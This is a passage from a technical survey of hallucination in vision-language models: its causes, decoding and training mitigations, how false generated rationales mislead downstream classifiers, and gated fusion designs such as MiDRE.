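Models score much lower when the question assumes that a missing object is in the image. LLaVA-1.5 rejected this false assumption only 6.3% of the time, and the best model rejected it about two-thirds of the time. Part of the drop comes from the format. Random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, but a model has to contradict the user to get this kind of question right.

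*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines three models on counting tasks in which the prompt states a number that doesn't match the image. Models compute attention in many parallel units called heads. Switching off a small set of heads, mostly in the early layers of the language model, made the models copy the prompt's number much less often and give answers that fit the image more often. This also worked for colors and didn't harm general performance.

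This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one part of the model and the answers changed. The image vectors must also have already carried usable information about the count. Qwen-VL and LLaVA-OneVision share many of these heads, which suggests that the copying comes from their shared language model.

A false caption on a news post can mislead the model in the same way. If the model writes a rationale from the image alone, as in one of the three calls Jana and colleagues use for sarcasm, it can't copy a false claim from the caption. But it also can't compare the caption with the image, so a detector needs a second step for that.

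### Attention on a growing text

*SAVAA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cause of hallucination that should get worse as an answer gets longer. The number of image tokens is fixed, but every new word adds a text token, and the attention weights of all tokens must add up to 1. Suppose there are 100 image tokens with a weight of 1 each before normalization and 20 text tokens with a weight of 5 each. The image gets 100 out of 200, or half of the attention. After 80 more text tokens with a weight of 5 each, it gets 100 out of 600, or 17%, although no token's weight before normalization has changed.

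Ren and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing LLaVA-1.5's predictions with and without the image at each position in its answers. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. It fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, which they take as a sign that hallucination becomes more likely as the text grows. But the gap would probably shrink even in a perfect description, because the model still receives the words already written when the image is removed. Once those words include "a bear stands in a river", they carry much of what the image shows, so the image adds less.

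Direct changes to attention are more informative. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attention scores of image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-7B by 1.2 on 200 test examples and had GPT-5-mini judge each word. Many hallucinated words disappeared, but others stayed and some new ones appeared. A stronger boost fixed most of the words that stayed, and lowering attention to the text fixed most of the rest. Too little attention to the image therefore causes some hallucinations, although the experiment doesn't establish that the length of the text is the cause.

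Attention can also go to the wrong parts of the image. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, divide a picture into regions by type, such as sofa and dog, and measure how widely attention spreads across them. With a share p_c of the attention on each of C types, the measure is

entropy = −(1 / log C) · Σ p_c · log p_c

The entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one type of region and 1 if attention is spread evenly. In LLaVA-1.5, it tended to be higher for invented objects than for real ones, most clearly in the middle layers. The researchers consider this a cause of hallucination on the visual side. However, when a model invents a dog, the image has no dog for attention to settle on, so the scatter may be a result of the dog's absence. Their second experiment is better evidence for a cause, because the models hallucinated less when the researchers pushed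 scattered attention heads toward the regions that the heads jointly favored.

### Errors that later sentences repeat

Once a model writes a false word, that word becomes input for everything it writes next. In their study of safety guards, Wang and colleagues give the example of a meme that shows a man holding a bottle of bleach, with a caption calling it medicine that kills "the virus". Thyme, a method that lets a model crop the image, first described the bottle as a container of cough drops. It then cropped the picture for a closer look, again described cough drops, and judged the meme a harmless political joke.

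The first mistake may have caused the second, but a single example can't establish this. The model may have misidentified the bottle as cough drops both times. A test would replace the first "cough drops" with "bleach", let the model continue, and count how often the later text and the verdict change. There is less evidence for this cause than for the others, although it follows directly from how generation works.

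Some decoding methods are designed to undo early mistakes. Ren and colleagues compare NoLan with one such method, OPERA, which detects an attention pattern associated with hallucination and can go back to an earlier position to choose a different word. OPERA raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE's random questions from 81.3 to 85.4. These questions have yes-or-no answers, so the result has little to do with errors that build up over several sentences.

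### Details that the encoder misses

When the encoder turns a patch of the picture into a vector, it can lose details such as a small word or the difference between two bottles. The language model must then predict those details from its prior alone.

The best evidence that perception fails comes from simple questions about visible things. *HumanSightBench* has 2,876 short-answer questions selected to be easy for people. Ambiguous questions were removed, and each image was checked for the evidence needed to answer, so that a wrong answer would point to perception and not to a misunderstood task. Models show consistent weaknesses on these questions, which range from reading text to visual tracking. A language prior is unlikely to explain all of these weaknesses, because expectations about typical scenes help little with reading an unfamiliar sign.

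But such a test covers the whole model, so a wrong answer could mean that the encoder lost the detail, that the connecting layer distorted it, or that the language model received it but didn't use it.

### Whether to blame the encoder or the decoder

In February 2026, Ren and colleagues tested the parts of a vision-language model separately and concluded that object hallucination comes mainly from the language decoder. Their first experiment used the questions from POPE's random set that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. Using only the model's image encoder, CLIP, they compared each image's vector with the vector of a sentence such as "A photo of a dog". This gave the right answer for 83% of the questions, which they took as evidence that the encoder had detected the objects and the decoder had not used that information.

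Their own figures undermine this for invented objects. LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8% on the full test, where half of the objects are present, which implies that about 81% of its errors were missed objects. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore get about 81% of the difficult questions right, almost as many as CLIP. CLIP's precision and recall also imply that it rejected only about one in six of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 invented. Either the image vectors also suggested those objects, or the similarity cutoff was too lenient to show whether they did.

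The second experiment compared LLaVA-1.5's predictions with and without the image. The KL divergence between them averaged 1.20 when the answer was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. Either a strong prior or weak information from the encoder would produce this result.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives better evidence that the decoder is at fault. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to vectors from earlier layers to see which answer they would produce. When the image contradicted a strong expectation, the vectors clearly contained the correct visual detail even when the final answer followed the expectation. How strongly the earlier layers encoded the detail correlated at only 0.20 with whether the model answered correctly. The gap between the last-layer scores of the correct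 and expected answers correlated at 0.85, but a high correlation is almost guaranteed there because those scores determine the answer.

These questions are the ones where a strong prior should cause the most errors, so they can't show which cause is more common. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the two causes independently. In one series of questions, the image stays the same while the text suggests a wrong answer more and more strongly. In the other, the image goes from the full scene to a close crop of the object. If a hint in the text causes the error, the error comes from the prior, and if the crop fixes it, the model got too little information from the full image. Wang, Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error, in proportions that differed systematically between models.

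Both sides can therefore be right. In the cab example, "suitcase" won because the image's 1.5-point advantage for "cab" was smaller than the prior's 2-point advantage for "suitcase". Either a weaker prior or clearer image information would have prevented the mistake. The NoLan experiments use everyday photos of mostly ordinary objects, which current encoders handle well. Memes contain small captions and poses that affect their meaning, so perception failures probably cause more of the errors there.

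### Subtracting the text-only prediction

NoLan changes the scores while the model writes. At every step it runs the model twice, once with the image and once without, and computes

new score = score with image + α · (score with image − score without image)

In the basic version, α is 1. The scores in the cab example become:

- suitcase: 3.0 + (3.0 − 3.5) = 2.5
- cab: 2.5 + (2.5 − 1.5) = 3.5
- dog: 1.0 + (1.0 − 1.5) = 0.5

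Softmax now gives "cab" a probability of 71% and "suitcase" 26%, so the model writes "cab".

The score with the image is the score without it, the prior, plus the change due to the image. The formula leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the image's contribution by 1 + α. With α at 1, the image's 1.5-point advantage for "cab" doubles to 3 points, which exceeds the prior's 2-point advantage for "suitcase". If the image's advantage for "cab" were only 0.9 points, doubling it would give 1.8, and "suitcase" would still score higher. If the encoder had represented a shadow as a suitcase, doubling would make the error worse.

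A second version, NoLan-Plus, adjusts α at each step:

α = 0.8 · (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Since tanh(1/γ) lies between 0 and 1, α can range from 0.8 to 1.6, and is highest when the image has hardly changed the prediction. The adjustment is smaller than that range suggests, because α would be about 1.45 at the average divergence for LLaVA-1.5's right answers and about 1.59 at the average for its wrong ones.

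On COCO photos, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.1% on POPE's random questions and from 79.0% to 83.8% on its adversarial questions. The largest gain for any model and dataset was 8.4 points. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 harder, open-ended questions, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 76% to 68% with NoLan-Plus, but only to 75% with the basic version. Generation took 37% longer per token with NoLan-Plus.

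Higher accuracy doesn't always mean fewer invented objects. From the precision and recall on POPE's random questions, one can work out how often a model claimed that an absent object was there:

| Model | Normal decoding | NoLan-Base | NoLan-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% |

For the newer Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.6% because the model missed far fewer real objects, but it also invented objects about twelve times as often. The model normally answers "yes" too rarely. If its text-only prediction leans toward "no", subtracting that prediction pushes it toward "yes" for present and absent objects alike. The extra invented objects could harm a classifier that reads the text more than the extra real objects help it.

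### Changing attention or internal vectors

Because a fixed attention boost gave mixed results, Zhang and colleagues vary its strength. After each word, their method estimates the risk of hallucination from how uncertain the model was and how weakly the image tokens support the word. The higher the risk, the stronger the boost for the next word. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because LLaVA-NeXT once mentioned, with very high confidence, a camera that wasn't in the image. The method beat earlier attention boosts on tests of free description with three models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. However, it can't prevent the risky word that triggers the boost, because the boost only starts with the next word.

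Other methods change the vectors inside the language model. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded these vectors for 5,000 pairs of faithful and hallucinated descriptions. While the model writes, their method moves vectors that resemble the hallucinated group toward the faithful one. Across three models, it cut CHAIRₛ, the share of captions with an invented object, by 13.9% to 46.8%. Even the largest cut would lower the 49.4% measured for LLaVA-1.5 in the previous section to about 26%.

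Stronger edits can damage the text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods of this kind made the output more repetitive and less coherent. The paper's own method, which edits only the weights most closely linked to hallucination, reduced hallucinations by 23.4% and kept 97.4% of general performance. Results also vary between tests. The method in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes words that the model would favor even without the image. The paper reports a large gain on MMHal-Bench but mixed results elsewhere.

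All these methods need access to the model's scores, attention or weights. A team that gets its rationales from a commercial model over the internet usually has none of these.

### Training the model to check the image

One way to change the model itself is to collect pairs of answers to the same question, one grounded and one hallucinated, and train the model to make the grounded answer more probable relative to the other. Khayatan and colleagues do this with questions that wrongly assume an object is in the image. They report that their models accept fewer false assumptions and do as well or better on other tests.

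Wang and colleagues first examined why cropping and zooming tools had done so little to improve rationales about memes. They counted a crop as focused if it covered less than 85% of the picture, a generous limit. With the search method DyFo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made a focused crop for only 12% to 15% of memes. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 28% to 40%, but its visual evidence scores were still 1.2 to 4.7 points lower with DyFo than without it. More zooming therefore does not guarantee a better description, since the crop also has to show the right thing. In one case, Thyme zoomed in on a person's face and an object in their hand, but the harmful part was the caption.

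One proposed solution is a training method called TCG-RL (tool-contrastive grounding reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same input, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. For every meme, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes eight responses and can crop, resize or rotate the image while writing. The reward has four parts: the correct format, the correct verdict, the visual evidence score, and a comparison with a rationale written without tools.

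The comparison works as follows. Before training, the original model writes one rationale for each meme without any tools, and the researchers store its visual evidence score, F_ref. If a new response has the score F, the extra reward depends on the difference:

- F − F_ref > ε: a bonus
- F − F_ref between −ε and ε: nothing
- F − F_ref < −ε: a penalty of the same size

The margin ε prevents small, possibly random differences in score from earning the bonus. Suppose F_ref is 0.73 and ε is 0.05. A response that crops the caption and scores 0.90 gets the bonus, while one that crops at random and scores 0.74 does not. The bonus is meant to make the model use a tool only when doing so improves the description.

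The table gives the visual evidence score for each version of the model, with the accuracy of its verdicts in parentheses.

| Training | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 (66.4) | 76.4 (56.9) | 81.4 (71.4) | 75.7 (60.2) |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 71.2 (74.0) | 74.8 (61.4) | 79.9 (76.6) | 75.6 (69.6) |
| TCG-RL without the comparison | 81.9 (74.8) | 88.1 (64.5) | 90.0 (78.2) | 86.7 (71.8) |
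| Full TCG-RL | 94.5 (78.0) | 97.0 (65.3) | 97.8 (77.3) | 95.8 (76.8) |

Standard training improved the verdicts on all four datasets but made the descriptions slightly worse, so a model can learn to classify better without learning to describe better. With TCG-RL, the share of statements that the checker rejected fell from 19–27% to 2–6%. This reduction is much larger than any achieved by changing the decoding, although the tests are different.

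There are two reasons to be cautious about its size. First, the reward and the test use the same scoring procedure, so the model may have partly learned what the checker accepts. Second, the bonus depends only on the two scores, not on whether the response used a tool, so a model can also earn it by making fewer and safer statements. The meme with the bleach shows how this might look. After TCG-RL, the model correctly judged the meme harmful, but its rationale, though not false, mentioned only "a product" and left out the most important fact, that the product was bleach.

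Better descriptions also did little to improve the verdicts. TCG-RL scored 17 to 23 points higher on visual evidence than Thyme, which has similar training but no reward for grounding, while the difference in accuracy ranged from −1.0 to +2.2 points. The model still misjudged 22% to 35% of the memes. A classifier given the model's rationales would therefore receive many wrong verdicts supported by mostly accurate descriptions, and checking those descriptions against the image would not reveal the mistake.

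## How a false rationale misleads a classifier

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported one of the earliest measurements of this damage in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained small language models on ScienceQA, a set of 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions, some with pictures. One model wrote a rationale, and a second used the question and rationale to choose an answer. When neither model had access to the picture, the second was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a model that answered without a rationale.

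The researchers looked at 50 of the wrong answers and found a hallucinated rationale in 56% of them. One question was whether two magnets would attract or repel each other. In the picture, a north pole faces a south pole, but the rationale had two south poles facing each other, and the second model answered "repel".

A rationale can match the annotated one almost word for word and still mislead the classifier. The generated rationales scored an average of 90.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures their overlap in wording with the annotated ones. Changing a few words in a rationale about magnets barely lowers this score but reverses the answer.

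Some right answers may also have come with hallucinated rationales, so the 56% doesn't prove that hallucinations caused the errors. Adding the image is a better test. Image captions raised accuracy only slightly, to 79.4%. Giving both models features from an image encoder raised it to 85.3% and eliminated 60.7% of the errors with hallucinated rationales.

| Input | Direct answer | Answer after a rationale |
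|---|---|---|
| Text only | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| Text and image features | 82.6% | 85.3% |

Writing a rationale first lowered the score by 3 points without the image and raised it by almost 3 with the image. But both models received the image features, so some of the gain may come from the second model using the image directly.

### From a false sentence to a wrong decision

In the cab example, the vision-language model writes that the street is almost empty and that the complaint about missing cabs is sincere.

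A text encoder turns these sentences into vectors without access to the photo, so "the street is almost empty" gets the same vector whether the street is empty or jammed. The classifier can detect a false sentence only by comparing its vector with the image's, and it learns to do that only if the comparison lowers its training loss.

Next, the classifier uses the vector as evidence for a class. In its training data, a complaint about missing cabs paired with a description of an empty street was probably usually sincere. The false description therefore lowers the score for "sarcastic", and the stated verdict lowers it further.

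Finally, the classifier adds everything up. Suppose it converts a total score s into a probability with 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), as logistic regression does, and the contributions (invented here) are:

| Input | Contribution to the score for "sarcastic" |
|---|---|
| The post's own text and photo | +1.5 |
| "The street is almost empty" | −0.8 |
| "The complaint is sincere" | −1.4 |
| Total | −0.7 |

In this case, the rationale lowers the classifier's probability of sarcasm from 82% to 33%, which changes a correct decision to a wrong one. The false description alone would have lowered it to 67% and the verdict alone to 52%, so neither would have changed the decision by itself.

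Irrelevant text also does damage, even when every sentence is true. Suppose the rationale also has sentences about the sky and the shop fronts, and the classifier averages the vectors of all sentences, as in the DIFAR setup. If the post is one sentence long and the rationale has nine, the post gets only a tenth of the weight in the average.

A rationale can mislead a classifier through a false visual fact, a wrong verdict or irrelevant text, and one of these problems can improve while another gets worse. Several of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested on safety guards improved the guards' verdicts but made their descriptions worse, so a classifier that read the guards' text would get better verdicts but more false facts.

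### False descriptions against the image

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested how vision-language models answer questions about an image when they also receive a false text. GPT-4o wrote the false texts, each of which was enough by itself to lead to a specific wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. On 1,000 questions about everyday photos, accuracy was:

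| Model | Image only | Image and false text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% |

Image-only accuracy didn't predict how well a model resisted misleading text. Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate of these models without the text, but its accuracy fell by 35 points with it. Telling the models to focus on the image had only a small effect.

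Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a different explanation. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions on which a passage and an image disagreed, for example about whether the sky is gray or blue. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, and found that a simple sum predicts the models' preferences:

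s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). The evidence from the text is e_T and that from the image is e_V. The researchers measured each by giving the model only that source. The model's preference without either source is π₀, and the weights β_T and β_V are the same for all questions.

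Suppose a model has a weight of 1.2 for images and 0.8 for text. If the text evidence is +4, the image evidence is −2 and there is no prior preference, the sum is 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8. The model then gives the text's answer a probability of 69%. A clear, confident sentence can be strong enough evidence to outweigh the image, even in a model that weights images more heavily.

The researchers fitted the weights on questions where they had degraded at most one source, then tested them on questions with other combinations. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that follows the more confident source explained 45% to 61%.

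The formula treats text and image as independent sources. That suits this experiment, where the passage doesn't come from the image, but it doesn't suit a rationale generated from the image. If the vision-language model misreads a blurry photo, a classifier may count its description as a second observation, even though it comes from the same photo. The blur also weakens the image evidence that could have corrected the mistake. With document images, even mild blur made Qwen3.5-4B switch from the image's answer to the text's, which suggests that memes with small captions are also at risk.

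### Arguments for the wrong answer

A single word in a verdict can influence a classifier. Jana and colleagues describe an error in which their detector labeled a post sarcastic, apparently because the word "sarcasm" appeared in the image. Rationales that end in a verdict often contain such words.

The wording of the argument can also matter. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, asked vision-language models whether statements about cancer scans matched the images. In one test, the models also received plausible but incorrect rationales, written either by a language model or by a clinician. The table gives recall, the share of false statements that the models identified as false:

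| Model | No rationale | Machine-written | Clinician-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| MedM-VL 3D | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MedM-VL 2D | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Three of the five models missed clearly more false statements when given the clinicians' text than when given the machine's text. MedM-VL 2D performed about the same with both, and Med-Flamingo did far worse with the machine's text. Nguyen and colleagues think that clinicians' text is more persuasive because it resembles the medical reports in the models' training data. That's plausible, but the texts probably differed in content as well as style, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

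Precision also makes the result less striking. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 0.50 without a rationale. If half the statements were false, as in the last two stages of the benchmark, the model flagged 96% of both the false and the true statements, so it couldn't tell them apart even without a rationale. With the clinicians' rationales, it flagged 74% of the false statements and about 83% of the true ones. The rationales changed the model's answers, but it's hard to say that they overrode something the model had seen correctly.

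These models are all large vision-language models that answer in words. A small classifier doesn't imitate medical writing, and it learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of text, so a false rationale could mislead it more or less easily than it misleads the larger models.

### The same text in three detectors

The DIFAR study of misinformation provides the most direct evidence on small classifiers. Wan and colleagues added text from four earlier methods to three trained detectors.

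The methods produce different kinds of text. MMD-Agent has a vision-language model reason in steps and use tools. Knowledge Card adds facts from specialized language models. EARAM analyzes whether a post fits common sense and how its text and image complement each other. EFND generates arguments for both possible verdicts.

The detectors differ mainly in how they combine their inputs. The CLIP-based detector passes the text and image embeddings to a few ordinary network layers. CAFE has separate modules that align the text with the image and estimate how ambiguous the pair is. COOLANT trains its embeddings by contrasting matched and mismatched pairs, and combines the embeddings using attention.

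The table shows the smallest and largest change in micro-F1, in points, across the four sources of text:

| Detector | Fakeddit | FakeNewsNet | FineFake | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −3.5 to −1.9 | −3.2 to −2.1 | −4.0 to −1.1 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| CAFE | −2.0 to −0.9 | +0.8 to +1.7 | −2.3 to +0.4 | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| COOLANT | −1.9 to +0.5 | +1.8 to +3.5 | −1.0 to +2.0 | +1.8 to +2.6 |

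The added text lowered CLIP's score in all 16 comparisons, by 2.3 points on average, but raised CAFE's score in 5 comparisons and COOLANT's in 11. The same text can therefore help one classifier and harm another.

Most of the individual differences here are too small to mean much. Each dataset has only about 1,000 articles, and the variation between test folds is often as large as the differences. The 16 losses with CLIP are also not independent, because the four comparisons on each dataset share a baseline. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a loss with every method on every dataset.

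Wan and colleagues suggest that more complex detectors are better at extracting useful information from rationales. COOLANT's results with EFND's text fit this idea. Its score rose on all four datasets, even though the text always includes an argument for the wrong verdict. A detector can't use such text by simply following the stated verdict, so it has to use some other signal, perhaps how well each argument fits the post.

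The way the detector processes the text may matter too. In the DIFAR setup, a language model called DeBERTa encodes the sentences. If the original CLIP detector used CLIP's own text encoder, whose vectors match its image vectors, switching to DeBERTa could have lowered accuracy regardless of the text's content. Averaging would also give a short post little weight beside a long rationale. Even DIFAR's own rationales, which Wan and colleagues filter for factual errors and relevance, lowered the CLIP detector's score on two datasets.

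Another test in the same study suggests that wrong verdicts are part of the problem. When GPT-4o was simply asked for a verdict and an explanation, its rationales lowered all three detectors' scores on Fakeddit by 2.9 to 3.8 points. Fakeddit is also the dataset where GPT-4o's direct verdicts trailed the detectors most. On the other three datasets, the same kind of text raised COOLANT's scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points but still lowered CLIP's. Four datasets aren't many, but this is the pattern one would expect if detectors partly follow GPT-4o's verdict.

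### Whether generated text helps on average

Many researchers report that generated text improves classification despite its errors. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), a paper on memes, reports significantly better detection when a classifier also gets interpretations written by a vision-language model. Jana and colleagues found that even vague rationales can help with sarcasm. In one example, the caption praises a dog as "well-behaved" at the vet. The rationale doesn't directly contradict this, but it hints at the joke by mentioning that the dog is being playful.

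Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested the general claim on 18 text-only tasks. They trained one version of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, to give only the answer and another to write a rationale first, using examples from GPT-3.5. With rationales, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of the four math tasks and also improved on two sets of science exam questions. It fell on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which include sentiment, topic and paraphrase classification.

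A method can therefore help on average and still be a poor choice for some tasks. The four math tasks gain at least 160 points in total, so the 11 tasks that got worse would have to lose about 15 points each to cancel that gain. Detecting sarcasm or hate is more like the tasks that got worse than like arithmetic, where working through the steps is a large part of finding the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the rationales caused the losses. On three tasks, they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, and the losses disappeared. The extra length and changed format therefore did not cause them.

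The rationales in the training data weren't obviously bad, either. GPT-4o rated 359 of 360 sampled ones as helpful, and a human reviewer disagreed with its one negative rating. The trouble came from the rationales that the trained model wrote during testing. The researchers examined 100 cases in which this model was wrong and the answer-only version was right:

- 57 rationales were illogical.
- 18 made sense but missed the point of the question.
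- 23 just restated the problem.
- 2 supported the right answer, but the model gave another one.

The model almost never contradicted its own rationale, even when the rationale was bad. It had no separate content branch that could override the text.

These models write their own rationales and don't look at images, so the results may not carry over to a small classifier that reads text from another source. Results for hateful memes are mixed as well. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *ExPO-HM* that earlier methods that explain a meme before classifying it did worse than simple training on labels. Their method, which uses a different training procedure, did better than both.

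### When verdicts get worse after training

A classifier learns how much weight to give a verdict from how often verdicts were right in the training data. If their accuracy later changes, the learned weight is wrong.

Suppose a classifier can judge 80% of posts correctly from their text and photo alone, and the rationale's verdict is right for 90% of the training posts. Suppose also that the two make mistakes independently and that both classes are equally common. The best weight for a source that is right with probability p is then log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.4 for the content and 2.2 for the verdict. The classifier therefore follows the verdict whenever the two disagree, and adding the rationale raises its accuracy on the training posts from 80% to 90%.

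Now suppose the verdicts are right for only 60% of new posts. Their weight should drop to 0.4, but it stays at 2.2 because training is over. The classifier still follows the verdict in every disagreement, so it is right only 60% of the time, 20 points worse than if it had ignored the rationale. The evidence from real posts varies in strength, so strong image evidence would sometimes outweigh the verdict and the loss would usually be smaller.

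A test on held-out posts from the same collection wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the verdicts on those posts would be about as good as in training. The verdicts could get worse when news breaks that the vision-language model's training data doesn't cover, or when a team switches to a cheaper model.

The training setup can also cause this drop in accuracy. In the ScienceQA experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the answering model on annotated rationales but tested it on generated ones. The annotated rationales were nearly always right, so the model had little opportunity to learn to discount false ones. Zhu and colleagues kept only the GPT-3.5 rationales that led to the correct answer, trying up to ten times per question. This removes bad examples, but it also removes the cases that could teach a model when to disregard a rationale.

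Generated reasoning can make a classifier worse on one class even when it helps overall. *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning* (2025) used such reasoning to classify emotions in text. Overall performance improved, but performance on "surprise", which made up only 3.3% of the test data, fell sharply. The paper suggests that the classifier learned false patterns from flawed reasoning in the few "surprise" examples it had. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 66 "surprise" test cases, but a drop in such a small class would barely change an overall score.

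One response is to train the classifier on false reasoning as well as correct reasoning. For fake news detection, *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025) uses the language model Llama 3 to write both correct and deliberately false reasoning about each article, then trains two text encoders to measure how well a piece of reasoning fits the article.

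## Letting the classifier learn how much to trust the rationale

A classifier that never takes a rationale as input avoids being misled by false ones but loses the useful information in good ones. Some researchers therefore build the classifier from two branches. The rationale branch takes the generated text, usually along with the original post, and the content branch takes only the post. A small learned function called a gate sets how much each branch contributes to the decision on each post.

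The idea is older than vision-language models. *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017) describes a unit that combines sources such as text and images. Each source has a gate that uses the features of all the sources to set how much its own source contributes for each example.

### Two gate settings for the same post

With two branches, the usual formula is

output = g₁ · (rationale branch) + g₂ · (content branch), with g₁ + g₂ = 1

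The gate computes a score for each branch, and softmax turns the two scores into weights.

In the cab example from the previous section, the post's own text and photo contributed +1.5 to the score for "sarcastic", and the false rationale contributed −2.2. A content branch would therefore give the post a score of +1.5, and a rationale branch that reads everything would give it −0.7. The result depends on the gate:

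| Weight of rationale branch | Weight of content branch | Combined score | Probability of sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.26 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.06 | 74% |

The decision changes at a rationale weight of 0.68, so the gate can give the rationale some weight and still classify this post correctly. But no gate can help when both branches are wrong, because any weighted average of two negative scores is negative. Jana and colleagues give an example in which both branches of their sarcasm detector, MiDRE, failed to detect the sarcasm of someone who had taped a calendar to the wall and written "I'm really classy".

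A fixed weight gives the invented empty street as much influence as an accurate description. A gate can do better only if it tends to give the rationale more weight on posts where the rationale is more useful. Attention weights individual words and image patches, while this kind of gate weights a whole branch. Filtering removes text before it reaches the classifier, but a softmax gate never outputs exactly zero, so at least a little of the rationale branch always gets through.

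The weights on the rationale and the content don't have to add up to 1. *MM-FusionNet* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a fake news detector that doesn't use generated rationales, computes one weight for the text and another for the image, each between 0 and 1. It can lower both, whereas a softmax gate that lowers the rationale's weight must raise the content's.

### What the gate learns from the label

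Many gates get no information about whether a rationale is true. They learn only from the correct label of each training post. Let r and c be the scores of the rationale and content branches, g the weight of the rationale branch, and p the resulting probability of sarcasm. If y is 1 for a sarcastic post and 0 for a sincere one, the training loss changes with g at the rate

dL/dg = (p − y) · (r − c)

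Training moves g in the direction that lowers the loss. For the cab post with g at 0.8, the loss changes with g at a rate of (0.44 − 1) · (−0.7 − 1.5), or about +1.2. The rate is positive, so training lowers the weight of the rationale branch for this post and for posts that give the gate similar inputs.

Now suppose the rationale still describes an empty street but concludes that the writer is being sarcastic, and the rationale branch's score rises to +2.5. The rate becomes negative, so training raises the rationale's weight even though the description is just as false. The gate therefore learns which rationales lead to correct labels, and it helps against hallucinations only when they lead to wrong decisions in a recognizable way.

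Some designs add a training signal for the weight itself, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FactGuard*, do for text-only news.

### Inside MiDRE

MiDRE prompts Qwen2-VL-7B separately for each of three rationales because, with a single prompt for all three, details from the image turned up in the rationale about the text, and vice versa.

The third prompt supplies both the image and the post's text. The paper describes it as a way to find contradictions between them, but the prompt printed in the appendix only instructs the model to analyze the text while ignoring the image, then to analyze the image together with any words inside it. For the cab post, no prompt would have the model check whether the photo contradicts the complaint, so the classifier would have to make that comparison itself.

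The classifier is built on Flan-T5-large, a language model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the answer. Each encoder layer contains both branches and a gate. The branches use the attention formula from the first section, with different queries:

- In the content branch, the queries come from the post's text, and the keys and values come from the image.
- In the rationale branch, the queries come from the post's text and all three rationales, and the keys and values come from the same image.

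Both branches therefore output information from the image, but they differ in which words they use to select it. In the cab example, the content branch would select image patches using only the complaint, while the rationale branch would also use the words "almost empty".

Jana and colleagues encode the post's text separately with a frozen CLIP encoder to keep the rationale out of the content branch. When they swapped the two text encoders, so that CLIP encoded the rationales, accuracy fell to 82.1%. The length of the rationales may partly explain the drop, since CLIP's text encoder normally accepts only 77 tokens.

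Protecting the stronger source in this way is useful because mixing it with weaker sources can degrade it. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, classified styles of humor from text, audio and video. In one setup where all three sources attended to each other, the accuracy of the text pathway alone fell from 74.9% to 56.4%. A gate applied after such mixing can't restore what the text pathway has lost.

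MiDRE's gate receives the outputs of both branches, joined end to end:

(g₁, g₂) = softmax(W₂ · GELU(W₁ · [rationale output; content output]))

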